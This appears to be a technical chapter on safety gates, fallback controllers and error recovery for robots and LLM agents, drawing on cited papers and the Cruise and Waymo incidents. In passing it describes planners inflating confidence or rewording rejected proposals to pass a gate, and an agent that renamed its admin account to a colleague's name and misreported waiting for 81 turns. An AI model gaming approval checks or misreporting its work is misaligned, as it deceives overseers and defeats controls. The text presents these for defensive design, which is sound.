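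Lin and colleagues show that good estimates for single steps don't give a good estimate for the whole task. An agent that completes each of 50 steps correctly 99 percent of the time completes all of them correctly 61 percent of the time if errors are independent, 99 percent if errors always fall in the same runs, and 50 percent if no two fall in the same run. An operator who needs the success rate for whole tasks therefore has to measure it directly.

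If the planner supplies the confidence estimate *p*, it can avoid asking a question by reporting a higher value. In the cancellation example, raising *p* from 0.97 to 0.999 is enough. This can happen without any intent to deceive, either because of an instruction hidden in a web page or because training rewarded finished tasks more than accurate estimates.

Choosing among many proposals has a similar effect even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a planner considers 20 actions that are all worth nothing, and the gate's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 1.9, so the gate will tend to approve an action just because it overestimated the action's value. A planner can exploit the same weakness by resubmitting a proposal. If a bad proposal has a 5 percent chance of passing each time the planner rewords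 it, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The gate should therefore take as little as possible from the planner. It can look up *H* by class of action and estimate *p* from audited results for that class. It can lower *p* when the planner states doubts, without raising it when the planner states confidence. To make repeated attempts less useful, the gate can judge the action and its arguments instead of the planner's explanation, and keep a rejection in force when only the wording changes. When the agent needs to ask, the gate should show the reviewer facts taken from the booking record, because a planner that writes its own approval request can influence the reviewer as easily as the score.

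## Falling back to a safe controller in robots

A robot may still be moving when a gate rejects every action its planner proposes. A booking agent can usually wait with little harm, but a rover heading for a wall can't. Engineers therefore prepare a second controller that keeps the robot safe without the planner, and they set a rule for when it takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed, has three parts. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe them as follows:

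- The advanced controller performs the task well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. It may be a neural network.
- The safe controller, which Phan and colleagues call the baseline controller, is simpler and may do nothing but brake. Engineers have verified that it keeps the robot safe if it takes over in time.
- The decision module, which engineers also verify, determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

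The three parts work in a short cycle:

1. Sensors report the robot's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module checks where that command could leave the robot one time step later.
4. If the safe controller could still keep the robot safe from there, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the decision module discards the command and gives control to the safe controller.

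The decision module is a gate that checks only whether a safe way out will remain after a command is carried out. It doesn't judge whether the command is useful for the task. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this keeps verification manageable, because proving safety doesn't become harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change that controller.

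The states from which the safe controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely form the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues define it as the largest set *R* in which every state *s* meets two conditions:

- *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*;
- *s* is not an unsafe state, such as a collision.

Here β(*s*) is the safe controller's command in state *s*, and *f* gives the next state. The first condition means the robot never leaves *R* while the safe controller is running.

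A robot can leave the recoverable set before it has broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A gate that checked only for contact would still approve this state.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a parcel robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement about 2 metres wide. At its top speed of 1 m/s and maximum turning rate of 0.5 radians per second, the robot turns with a radius of 2 metres. If it is heading away from the path at an angle θ, it drifts another 2(1 − cos θ) metres during this turn before it runs parallel to the path.

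Suppose the robot is half a metre off the path and its safe controller keeps driving at full speed. If the robot is heading away from the path at 30 degrees, its distance from the path peaks at 0.77 metres. At 45 degrees, the distance reaches 1.09 metres, which exceeds the limit. Both starting states are within the limit, but the controller can recover only from the first. Jäger and colleagues simulated their own safe controller from different starting positions and recorded how far the robot strayed.

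### Why control has to change early

For a safe controller that simply brakes, the edge of the recoverable set depends on the braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 1 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², this distance is 0.25 metres. If the decision module waited until an obstacle was 0.25 metres away, the robot would hit it, because the robot keeps moving while its sensors, computer and brakes respond. With a total delay of τ, the robot needs

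*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*).

A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 0.30 metres, so the robot needs 0.55 metres in total. The table shows how this changes.

| Situation | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, braking at 2 m/s², delay of 0.3 s | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.55 m |
| Delay doubles to 0.6 s | 0.60 m | 0.25 m | 0.85 m |
| Speed doubles to 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.00 m | 1.60 m |
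| Braking halves to 1 m/s², for example on a wet floor | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
| Robot accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay | 0.35 m | 0.42 m | 0.77 m |

The last row matters because the advanced controller may still be speeding up when the danger appears. If the obstacle is moving towards the robot, the switch has to happen at a greater distance. In the first case the robot needs 0.8 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.12 metres in that time. The decision module would have to switch to the safe controller while the person is still 1.67 metres away.

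Engineers should calculate a robot's stopping distance using the longest plausible delay, not the average. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a learned model that predicts the results of a robot's actions with a fixed safety check. On the robot's own computer, decisions with the learned model took a median of 590 milliseconds, and the slowest 1 percent took at least 870. The fixed check took 14 milliseconds. At 1 m/s, a robot that waited for the model could travel 0.87 metres before it began to brake, so Zhong and colleagues keep the model out of the part of the system that stops the robot.

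Phan and colleagues list three ways to make the decision module switch early enough. The module can shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one step, and switch whenever the robot is outside the smaller set. It can simulate the proposed command for one step. Or it can calculate every state the robot could reach within a step, and switch if any of them lies outside the recoverable set. Shrinking the set is simple but causes more false blocks, because the check doesn't depend on the advanced controller's proposed command. Simulation is more precise but requires a model that predicts a single, accurate outcome.

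A large margin also restricts where the robot can go. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, the rover needs 0.85 metres of clear floor at 1 m/s but only 0.36 metres at 0.5 m/s. Slowing the robot near obstacles can therefore avoid many switches to the safe controller without reducing protection.

### Giving control back

In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a rover that braked for a passing pedestrian would never finish its delivery. If control returns too soon, the advanced controller may repeat the command that caused the switch. Rapid switching between the two controllers can make a robot unstable even when each would be stable on its own.

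Jäger and colleagues require the safe controller to stay in charge for a minimum period, called the dwell time. The decision module then returns control to the advanced controller if that controller's next command would keep the robot in the safe region. The delay gives the robot time to settle, but it does not guarantee that the advanced controller will do better for more than one step.

One version of the Neural Simplex Architecture simulates the advanced controller for a set number of steps and gives it back control only if it would not trigger another switch in that time. A simpler version waits until the robot's state is far enough from the switching boundary. Both create a gap between the thresholds for leaving the advanced controller and returning to it, like the hysteresis in the rules for execution modes. Neither weakens the safety guarantee, because the decision module still checks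 every command after the return. In experiments, Phan and colleagues found that the exact number of steps or size of the gap made little difference.

The architecture also retrains the neural network that caused the switch. While the safe controller drives, the network keeps outputting commands, but they don't reach the motors. The system simulates each command for one step, gives it a large penalty if it would take the robot out of the recoverable set, and trains the network on the result. It doesn't train the network on the safe controller's commands, because the network might then learn to imitate that controller's cautious, less effective behaviour.

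An experiment with a simulated inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem, supports this choice. Phan and colleagues trained networks for a million time steps in two ways. When a network issued an unrecoverable command, one method replaced the command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. The other method trained the network on its own command, with a penalty. In test runs from the same 1,000 starting states, the networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command every time, while the penalised networks never did. A filter that silently corrects a controller during training can therefore leave the controller dependent on the filter.

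The pendulum is a small system, and the design assumes that both controllers receive the robot's full state, which real sensors rarely provide. Retraining during operation also produces an untested network. This does not undermine the design's safety, which depends on the decision module and the safe controller, but the network could perform the task worse than before.

### What to do after stopping

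Braking prevents a collision but doesn't get the robot past the obstacle. Zhong and colleagues define a "fallback ladder" for cases in which their safety check rejects every action the robot is considering:

1. **Safe stop.** The robot performs a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which it may operate.
2. **Recover.** It reverses to the most recent state in which it had an acceptable action.
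3. **Replan.** It generates more candidate actions, makes them shorter and more varied, and checks them again.
4. **Escalate.** It asks a person to take over by remote control and saves its observations for later analysis.

The safety check approves an action only if the robot could still perform the braking manoeuvre, the first step of the fallback, after carrying out the approved part. This applies the Simplex principle to a choice among 8 or 16 candidate actions.

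The ladder needs more detail before anyone can program it. According to the paper, the robot tries the steps in order until one succeeds. But a safe stop is always supposed to be available, so a robot that followed this rule literally would stop and never try anything else. The designer has to define success at each step, for example as having an acceptable action again within five seconds. The robot also needs to check again before reversing, since someone may have walked behind it.

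Zhong and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated tasks, with 600 episodes for each configuration. The table gives the share of episodes with each outcome.

| Configuration | Task success | Collision | Robot stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Check for immediate collisions | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full check, including stopping distance | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
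| Full check and learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The full check prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Ranking the acceptable actions then made the robot more successful and reduced its need for fallback, since it was less likely to choose an action that led to a dead end. The paper calls the frequency of each step an important measure but reports only the total, 8 percent. That could be mainly short stops or mainly calls for help, which would require very different numbers of staff. People intervened in 12 percent of episodes with the complete system, so at least a third of those episodes did not involve the ladder. Nobody has yet tested it on a physical robot.

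### When the last resort has weaker assurance

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system in which braking is also the last resort, but with less assurance of safety. An existing driving model proposes paths, and a rule-based verifier checks them for collisions, lane keeping and other criteria. If the verifier rejects every path, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) selects from 15 types of manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The system generates several versions of the manoeuvre, and the verifier checks each one. If none passes, the vision-language model receives the reasons and may try again. The car brakes if no version passes within the allowed number of attempts.

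This final braking does not have to pass the verifier, and *AutoAgent0* states that it therefore lacks the assurance of an approved manoeuvre. In Zhong and colleagues' system, by contrast, the robot may act only if it can still stop safely afterwards. Without such a condition, a car may already be too close to brake when it finds no acceptable path.

In tests on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of unusual driving situations, adding recovery manoeuvres to braking let one driving model complete more routes but also led to more collisions. On its own, the model completed 63.4 percent of routes and had 44.5 collisions per 100 routes. With the verifier and improved object detection, and with braking as the only fallback, it completed 74.0 percent and had 5.0 collisions. Adding recovery manoeuvres raised completion to 83.4 percent and collisions to 14.5, or about one more collision for every additional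 completed route. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the collisions were, which these counts don't measure.

Having more manoeuvres is not enough to improve results. When the system selected them at random, it completed 73.0 percent of routes with 21.0 collisions per 100, which was worse than braking on both measures. The right manoeuvre depends heavily on the scene. In one test the car had to drive around a construction site, while in another it had to wait for an obstacle to clear.

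The simulator also paused while the vision-language model worked on a recovery plan. With Claude Opus 5, a request took a median of 4.7 seconds, during which a car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 47 metres. The paper states that its results don't demonstrate protection during such a delay. On a real road, a model this slow could help plan the recovery once the car had stopped, but a separate, faster controller would have to stop it.

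### When stopping is dangerous

Standing still is a safe state for a slow rover on level ground, but some robots can't stop without causing harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the examples of robots that are balancing, carrying a person, or holding a hot or fragile object.

A legged robot in mid-stride falls if it freezes. Engineers often approximate its balance as an upside-down pendulum with its weight at height *h*. If the robot is moving forward at speed *v*, it can come to rest over its next foothold only if it places that foot a distance

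*x* = *v*√(*h*/*g*)

ahead of its centre of mass, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.8 metres and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the distance is about 14 centimetres. The safe controller therefore has to finish the step and place the foot correctly. Its recoverable set depends on how far and how quickly the leg can move, so a robot walking too fast may need several steps to stop.

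A robot arm holding a heavy part can stop in several ways. If the controller cuts power to the motors, the arm may drop the part unless it has mechanical brakes and a gripper that stays closed without power. If the motors hold the arm in place, they keep using energy and may overheat. Lowering the part onto a nearby surface and then stopping may be a better fallback. The survey also lists retreating under control, moving to a stable support and continuing with less force as alternatives to an immediate stop.

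The robot has to reserve resources for these responses. Before it picks up the part, it should have a place to put it down and enough battery power to do so. The load also changes the robot's braking distance, so the decision module has to update the recoverable set when the robot picks something up. Like the emergency actions in AuthGuard-R, the safe manoeuvre needs authorisation before the mission begins, because there may be no time to request it later.

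The survey recommends that force limits, collision reflexes and brakes work independently of the robot's general reasoning. They must also respond before the hazard becomes unrecoverable. The legged robot may have only a fraction of a second to respond, which is too short to call a remote model or person.

### A pull-over that caused harm

Moving to a safer place can be as dangerous as stopping in the wrong one. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and so made the car leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was.

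Pulling over is a reasonable response to many faults, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision. After the car hits a person, however, pulling over is safe only if the system has confirmed that the person is clear of the car. The fallback needed this check, but the car pulled over without it because it had misclassified the impact.

A designer can make the choice depend less on a correct classification. After contact with a person or an unidentified object, the car could by default hold its brakes, switch on its hazard lights and call for help, then move only once someone has confirmed that the area around and underneath it is clear. Staying put leaves some risk from other traffic, but people usually have time to correct that decision if it is wrong, whereas moving wrongly may injure someone within seconds. The recovery step in Zhong and colleagues' ladder needs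 a similar rule, because a robot that reverses after a collision could also drag or crush someone.

### When a whole fleet asks for help

A safe state that works for one vehicle can fail when many vehicles enter it together. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that several of Waymo's driverless taxis stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

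Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they occasionally sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the company said that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but that a spike in these requests had delayed responses. According to the trade publication IoT Insider, Waymo said that the outage had exposed limits in procedures designed during its early deployment.

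A fleet can overwhelm a team of operators that normally has staff to spare. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1 percent chance of requesting help in any minute, and 20 operators can each answer one request a minute. The cars make 10 requests a minute on average, and if they ask independently, the team can handle the demand in more than 99 percent of minutes. The team falls behind when more than 20 cars ask in the same minute.

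A power cut makes many cars ask at the same time. If it raises each car's chance of asking to 5 percent a minute, the fleet initially makes 50 requests a minute, and the team can answer only 20. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the backlog grows until the cars still driving make only as many requests as the team can answer. The number of waiting cars then approaches

*N* − *k*/*q* = 1,000 − 20/0.05 = 600,

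where *N* is the number of cars, *k* the number of answers per minute and *q* each driving car's chance of asking in a minute. Each of these cars waits about half an hour. Doubling the staff would reduce the number waiting to 200, as would halving the rate of requests. Doing both would remove the backlog.

These numbers are illustrative, and the real situation could be worse because stationary cars get in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of Waymo's cars were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. A better queue would prioritize a car blocking a junction over a parked one. The system could also group requests with the same cause, so that one decision about a dark junction applied to every car waiting there, as long as each car still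 checked for traffic and pedestrians itself.

A car that asks for confirmation only when it reaches the junction blocks traffic while it waits. It could instead send the request when it first detects the dark signal and pull over if no answer arrives in time. The time limit and pulling over are both part of the fallback.

Eventually, Waymo told its whole fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves, according to company comments quoted by the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Such an order works like a move to a lower execution mode. An operator can prepare it in advance and set a trigger, such as a certain number of waiting cars or a sharp rise in requests from one area. Returning the cars in waves also keeps them from all needing help at once on the way.

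Waymo also planned a software update to let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This would lower *q* in the calculation above, but it would also remove some human checks. The 7,000 successful crossings offer some support for the change. If the cars had made all of them unaided and without serious errors, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.04 percent. But the total may include crossings that staff had confirmed, which are the ones where the car was least certain. The relevant evidence would be how often staff overruled a car's proposed action.

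The previous section's rule used a fixed penalty for asking a question, but here the penalty rises with the length of the queue. A confirmation that takes ten seconds on an ordinary day may take half an hour in a power cut, while the car blocks a lane. The gate should therefore use the current waiting time when it compares asking with the alternatives. A long queue doesn't make an uncertain crossing safe, so parking or turning around will often be the better alternative.

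Insurance Journal quoted Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, as arguing that if a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should require proof that its cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut communications as well as power, so cars might get neither remote help nor an order to park. A convincing test would disconnect many cars from the operator at once, in simulation or on a closed course, and check that each can still stop somewhere safe without blocking emergency vehicles.

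## Recovering from errors in software agents

A software agent can usually stop immediately without causing a physical accident, but it may leave changes half-finished. Suppose a customer wants a later flight. The booking agent has to charge an $80 fare difference, cancel the old reservation and book the new one. If it stops after the cancellation but before the new booking, the customer has paid and has no flight. The system therefore has to find out which changes took effect, then finish the remaining steps, reverse the completed ones or hand the case to a person.

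*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A time limit would have ended the wait sooner but would not have restored the account's name.

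### What the system knows after a failure

The right response depends mainly on whether the failed action took effect, and each kind of trigger leaves the system with different information.

- After a tool error, the service has replied, and usually nothing has changed. If the error is temporary, such as an overloaded server, the system can retry. If a record doesn't exist, the same call will fail again, so the planner needs a different step.
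- After a timeout, the system doesn't know whether the action took effect, and it has to find out before doing anything that depends on the answer.
- After a rejection by the gate, the action has not taken effect. The planner can try another permitted action or ask for approval.
- When a budget of calls, time or money runs out, the completed steps remain in force and the others will not happen. The system ends the run and reports both.
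- After an alarm from a monitor, actions that seemed to succeed may be wrong. The system blocks further changes, moves the agent to a lower execution mode and has someone check what it has already done.

A forbidden action that succeeds raises no error, so it triggers recovery only if a monitor or an audit detects it. Agents rarely notice such actions. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems of cooperating agents. In 72 percent, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information. The percentages are approximate because a language model made these judgements, but they suggest that alarms should come from a separate check.

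Careless error handling can also hide a failure. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A run that can't continue should end with a clear report of failure.

### Retrying without paying twice

Suppose the booking agent requests the $80 payment and waits 30 seconds for a reply. The payment service charges the card within a second, but the network loses the reply. The agent cannot distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If it sends a new request, the customer pays $160.

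An identifier shared by both attempts, usually called an idempotency key, prevents this:

1. Before the first attempt, the dispatcher creates a unique identifier for the payment and saves it with the exact request.
2. The service charges the card and stores the identifier with the result.
3. After the timeout, the dispatcher resends the saved request with the same identifier.
4. The service recognises the identifier, returns the stored result and doesn't charge the card again.

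If the first request never arrived, the service finds no record of the identifier and makes the payment. The retry is therefore safe in both cases, as long as the service still has its record of the identifier.

Language models make this harder because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model writes the request anew for each attempt. Some systems calculate the identifier from the request's content. If the model first writes "flight change" and then "change of flight", the two requests have different identifiers and the customer pays twice. The service can also charge too little. If two passengers on one booking each owe $80 and their requests are identical, it will treat the second as a repeat and charge only once. The dispatcher should therefore create one identifier for each intended payment and handle retries without consulting the model.

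If a service doesn't accept identifiers, the system can look for the payment in the customer's account before trying again. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the payment failed, because the service may still be processing it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) never counts a missing reply, a timeout or a crash as evidence that an action didn't happen. If the system can't establish whether the payment went through, it should escalate to a person. This may take an hour, but an unpaid fare is usually easier to correct than a second charge that the customer discovers later.

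### Undoing completed steps

In *GoEx* (2024), Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed letting a language model act first and having a person judge the result, which is often easier than judging the code. This is acceptable only if mistakes can be reversed or their damage limited, so GoEx combines undo with what the paper calls damage confinement.

GoEx can undo a change in two ways. Reversal runs an opposite operation, such as deleting a row that the agent added. Versioning keeps the earlier state, either by leaving a database transaction open until the user accepts the change or by storing files in Git, a version-control system. An open transaction can be undone reliably, but other users may have to wait until the first user accepts or rejects the change. Reversal avoids this wait, but it may not restore the earlier state if the opposite operation is faulty.

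A developer can supply the reverse operation in advance. Otherwise, the language model writes it, and GoEx can test it on a small imitation of the database in an isolated container. The model also generates the imitation, so if it has misunderstood the data, the test may contain the same mistake. A tool's name isn't enough to determine the reverse operation, because the arguments determine which messages a "delete message" call removes. Some actions are reversible only with preparation. For example, GoEx's designers suggest saving a copy of an email before deleting it.

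Later systems mostly build on sagas, a method from database research. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones, each with a compensating operation that can reverse its effects. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares these operations when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of executed actions, which a separate undo agent uses to reverse them. *RAC* criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find each compensating operation and its inputs, because recovery can then fail through the same kind of error as the original action.

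In the flight change, suppose the agent has charged the $80 and cancelled the old reservation when the new booking fails. Compensation in reverse order would restore the old reservation and then refund the money, but another customer may already have taken the seat. The agent should therefore secure the new flight before it cancels the old one. In general, it should take the step that is hardest to reverse as late as the task allows. Compensating actions can themselves time out, so a refund needs its own identifier and a limit on retries.

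In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly. First, the system must have a full record of that state. Second, the agent, or whoever else is responsible for recovery, must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. Third, no one outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A complete audit log by itself meets only the first condition.

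Even an exact restoration can do damage if someone else has since changed the same data. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer change it, and then compared ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file recovered its original state but erased the other writer's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row another user had since added. An undo operation should therefore check that nothing has changed since the agent acted, just as a gate does before dispatch.

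Designs differ on whether permission to act includes permission to undo the action. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that authorises an action on some condition also authorises its compensation if the condition later becomes false. Zhang would treat compensation as a new operation that needs its own authority. Automatic permission speeds up recovery, and without it a demoted agent may be unable to reverse its own actions. But a refund triggered by a false alarm loses money. A reasonable compromise is to authorise in advance only compensation limited to the original transaction, such as a refund of at most $80 to the same card, and to require approval for anything broader.

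### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can send a correction to an earlier message, but a recipient who has read the original still knows what it said. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore distinguishes compensatable actions, whose effects a further action can offset, from irreversible ones, such as deleting an account archive or completing a financial settlement. The paper's interface shows users which steps the system can and can't restore before they roll back a task, so that they don't expect an "undo" button to reverse everything.

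GoEx relies on damage confinement for such actions. An assistant may have permission to read email but not to send it, or may receive the credentials for a chat service but not for the user's bank. How well this works depends on the rule that grants access. In the version that Patil and colleagues describe, GoEx checks whether the user's request contains a service's name, which is a crude guide to what the task needs.

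Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes of reversibility, from R0 for reading to R4, which includes any delivery of content to outsiders. By default, their gate refers calls in the three highest classes to a person. R1 covers changes that the system can undo exactly. If a change qualifies for R1 only because the system saves a copy first, the gate must confirm that the copy exists before allowing the call. If saving fails, the call returns to its higher class.

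Their draft list covers 536 real tools. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 are in R4, so undo alone can't protect an agent with a broad set of tools. The boundaries between classes are uncertain. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the list, and most of the reviewer's other ratings were higher. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. When those facts are unknown, the cautious choice is the higher class.

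The classes also did little to reduce requests for approval. In recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that required it before every write. The classes are mainly useful for deciding which steps need preparation or should come last. For example, the booking agent can draft the customer's confirmation early, but the dispatcher should hold it until the new reservation exists.

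### Restarting from a saved point

Long-running agents often save their state at checkpoints so that they can continue after a crash. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's internal state, such as its context and beliefs, from the state of the world that its actions have changed. A checkpoint restores only the internal state. If an agent saves a checkpoint, pays $80 and then crashes, the restored agent has a record of deciding to pay but not of having paid. Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored by current frameworks can repeat payments this way.

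Zhang's Agent libOS, software that runs agents and controls their access to outside services, prevents this by recording each operation in three stages:

1. It prepares the operation by saving what it is about to do and reserving the necessary permission and budget.
2. It checks the permissions and relevant state again, then dispatches the request to the outside service.
3. It settles the operation by recording whether the action succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome.

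After a crash, the software inspects these records before the agent continues. If there is no record, the request never went out. If a record exists but the software can prove that dispatch had not begun, it cancels the operation and releases what it had reserved. If dispatch may have begun, it treats the outcome as unknown and doesn't send the request again. It may query the service for a receipt if the developer has provided a way. Otherwise, it marks the task as needing attention and stops it from continuing automatically.

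Zhang tested this by crashing worker processes at six points in the sequence. A separate service-side ledger recorded what had arrived, so the test didn't depend on the agent's own records. The software met the criteria for passing in all six cases: the service received each request at most once, work with an unknown outcome stayed marked for attention, and a second restart changed nothing. In another test, a language model issued a partial refund in a simulated customer portal during a task that continued after a restart. None of the three runs produced a duplicate refund.

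The test covers only six prepared crash points, but these are the moments at which duplicates arise. The software guarantees that it won't blindly resend a request, but not that every payment happens exactly once, because a service that ignores identifiers could still charge twice. This safeguard also makes some payments wait for a person.

Restoring a checkpoint must not restore old permissions. Suppose the booking agent saved its state in Extended mode, and the system later moved it to Propose mode after a series of errors. Restarting the agent in Extended mode would undo that demotion. Agent libOS prevents this by applying the current restrictions, including any revoked permissions, when it restores a checkpoint.

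Restarting an agent helps little when its plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, so the latest checkpoint often already contains it. Researchers have also studied recovery little. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works, mostly on agents that keep their memory between tasks, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

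### Loops and call limits

Retries, new plans and restarts all repeat work, so each needs a limit. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) show that even a safe action can get stuck in a loop. They tested language models as the planner for a humanoid robot, using text commands and artificial sensor readings. One rule told the model to call `stop()` if the camera disconnected. In an early run, the camera was off and a person was nearby when the operator gave a command worded to get around the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, called `stop()` hundreds of times without finishing its turn, so it could not respond to the operator again.

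The researchers then limited the model to 20 tool calls per turn. In the reported runs, this limit took effect on 21 turns, mostly in two of the five 100-turn sessions that used Gemini with a shortened conversation history. The logged calls on those turns contained no safety violation, so a gate that checked each call separately would have found nothing to block. The model was right to call `stop()` when the camera was disconnected, and its only error was calling it repeatedly.

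The limit on calls has to sit outside the model because it exists to stop a model that fails to end its turn. An instruction to make at most 20 calls would depend on that same model to count them and obey. A counter in the dispatcher works whatever the model writes. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend a watchdog, a fixed program that monitors the model's loop from outside and can end it.

A cap on each turn doesn't stop the loop from recurring on the next turn, as it did in those two sessions. The system therefore also needs to call a person after a set number of turns hit the cap. When a turn hits the cap, the system should leave the robot stopped and block further movement, but the operator's stop command should still work.

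Limits also multiply when several layers retry independently. If the tool, the dispatcher and the planner each make three attempts, a failing service can receive 27 requests. One layer should handle retries and notify the others when its retries have failed. The budget should also keep a reserve for recovery, because an agent that uses its last call to cancel the old flight can't book the new one or restore the old. If the dispatcher sets aside five calls at the start, it can use them to complete or compensate for a change after the ordinary budget runs out.

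Recovery also includes detecting that an error is over. In four of five sessions with the full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands after the camera had reconnected, for up to eight turns in a row, because it relied on an earlier message that the camera was off. Shortening the history fixed this but nearly doubled the model's safety violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. A safer design keeps the error status outside the conversation and has the dispatcher update it from a new sensor reading before each command.

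### Replanning after a failure

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) moves most of error recovery out of the model's conversation. A language model first writes a graph of tool calls that shows which calls need the results of others. A separate program then runs the calls, in parallel where possible. If a tool call fails, the program sends the error and the results of neighbouring steps to a second, narrower model call. This "micro-planner" can try different arguments, choose another tool or skip the step.

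KAIJU also reviews the plan as results arrive, and its three modes, which Guerin and Guerin call execution modes, determine how often. The modes don't change what the agent is allowed to do.

- In Reflect mode, a model reviews the results after each group of calls, before the calls that depend on them start.
- In nReflect mode, it reviews them after a fixed number of completed calls.
- In Orchestrator mode, a short model call examines every result and can add steps, cancel pending ones or request a full review.

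On ten astronomy problems that needed current data, nReflect took 25 seconds on average, Reflect 31 and Orchestrator 46, and all three finished every problem. The standard ReAct loop took 44 seconds and finished eight. The tests used the old GPT-4.1 and mainly involved gathering information. In an agent that changes records, nReflect's faster approach can start a step before the result it uses has been reviewed, so Reflect's checks fit better before a payment or cancellation.

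KAIJU can't ask the user for help during execution, so it has to find another way with the tools it has or report that it can't do the task. In one test, the ReAct agent found that a software package was missing and asked whether to install it, while KAIJU finished the calculation by other means. Trying alternatives is useful when they are harmless, but the booking agent may lack a customer's consent, which no other tool can supply.

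### Whether to tell the model why the gate blocked it

KAIJU also hides the gate's decisions by returning only a generic error for a blocked call, so the model can't tell a blocked call from a failed tool. Guerin and Guerin argue that a model given the reason for each rejection can rephrase its request until one gets through a gap in the rules. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

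That study is weaker support than it seems because its defences, as Guerin and Guerin describe them, relied on training, prompts or filters. A fixed rule that correctly identifies protected reservations still works when the agent has its full text. Secrecy helps mainly when a rule has gaps, as rules that search shell commands for dangerous patterns often do. Even then, the model may learn something from whether an attempt succeeds. *KAIJU*'s experiments measure speed and task completion, so they don't show how much hiding the reason hinders an attacker.

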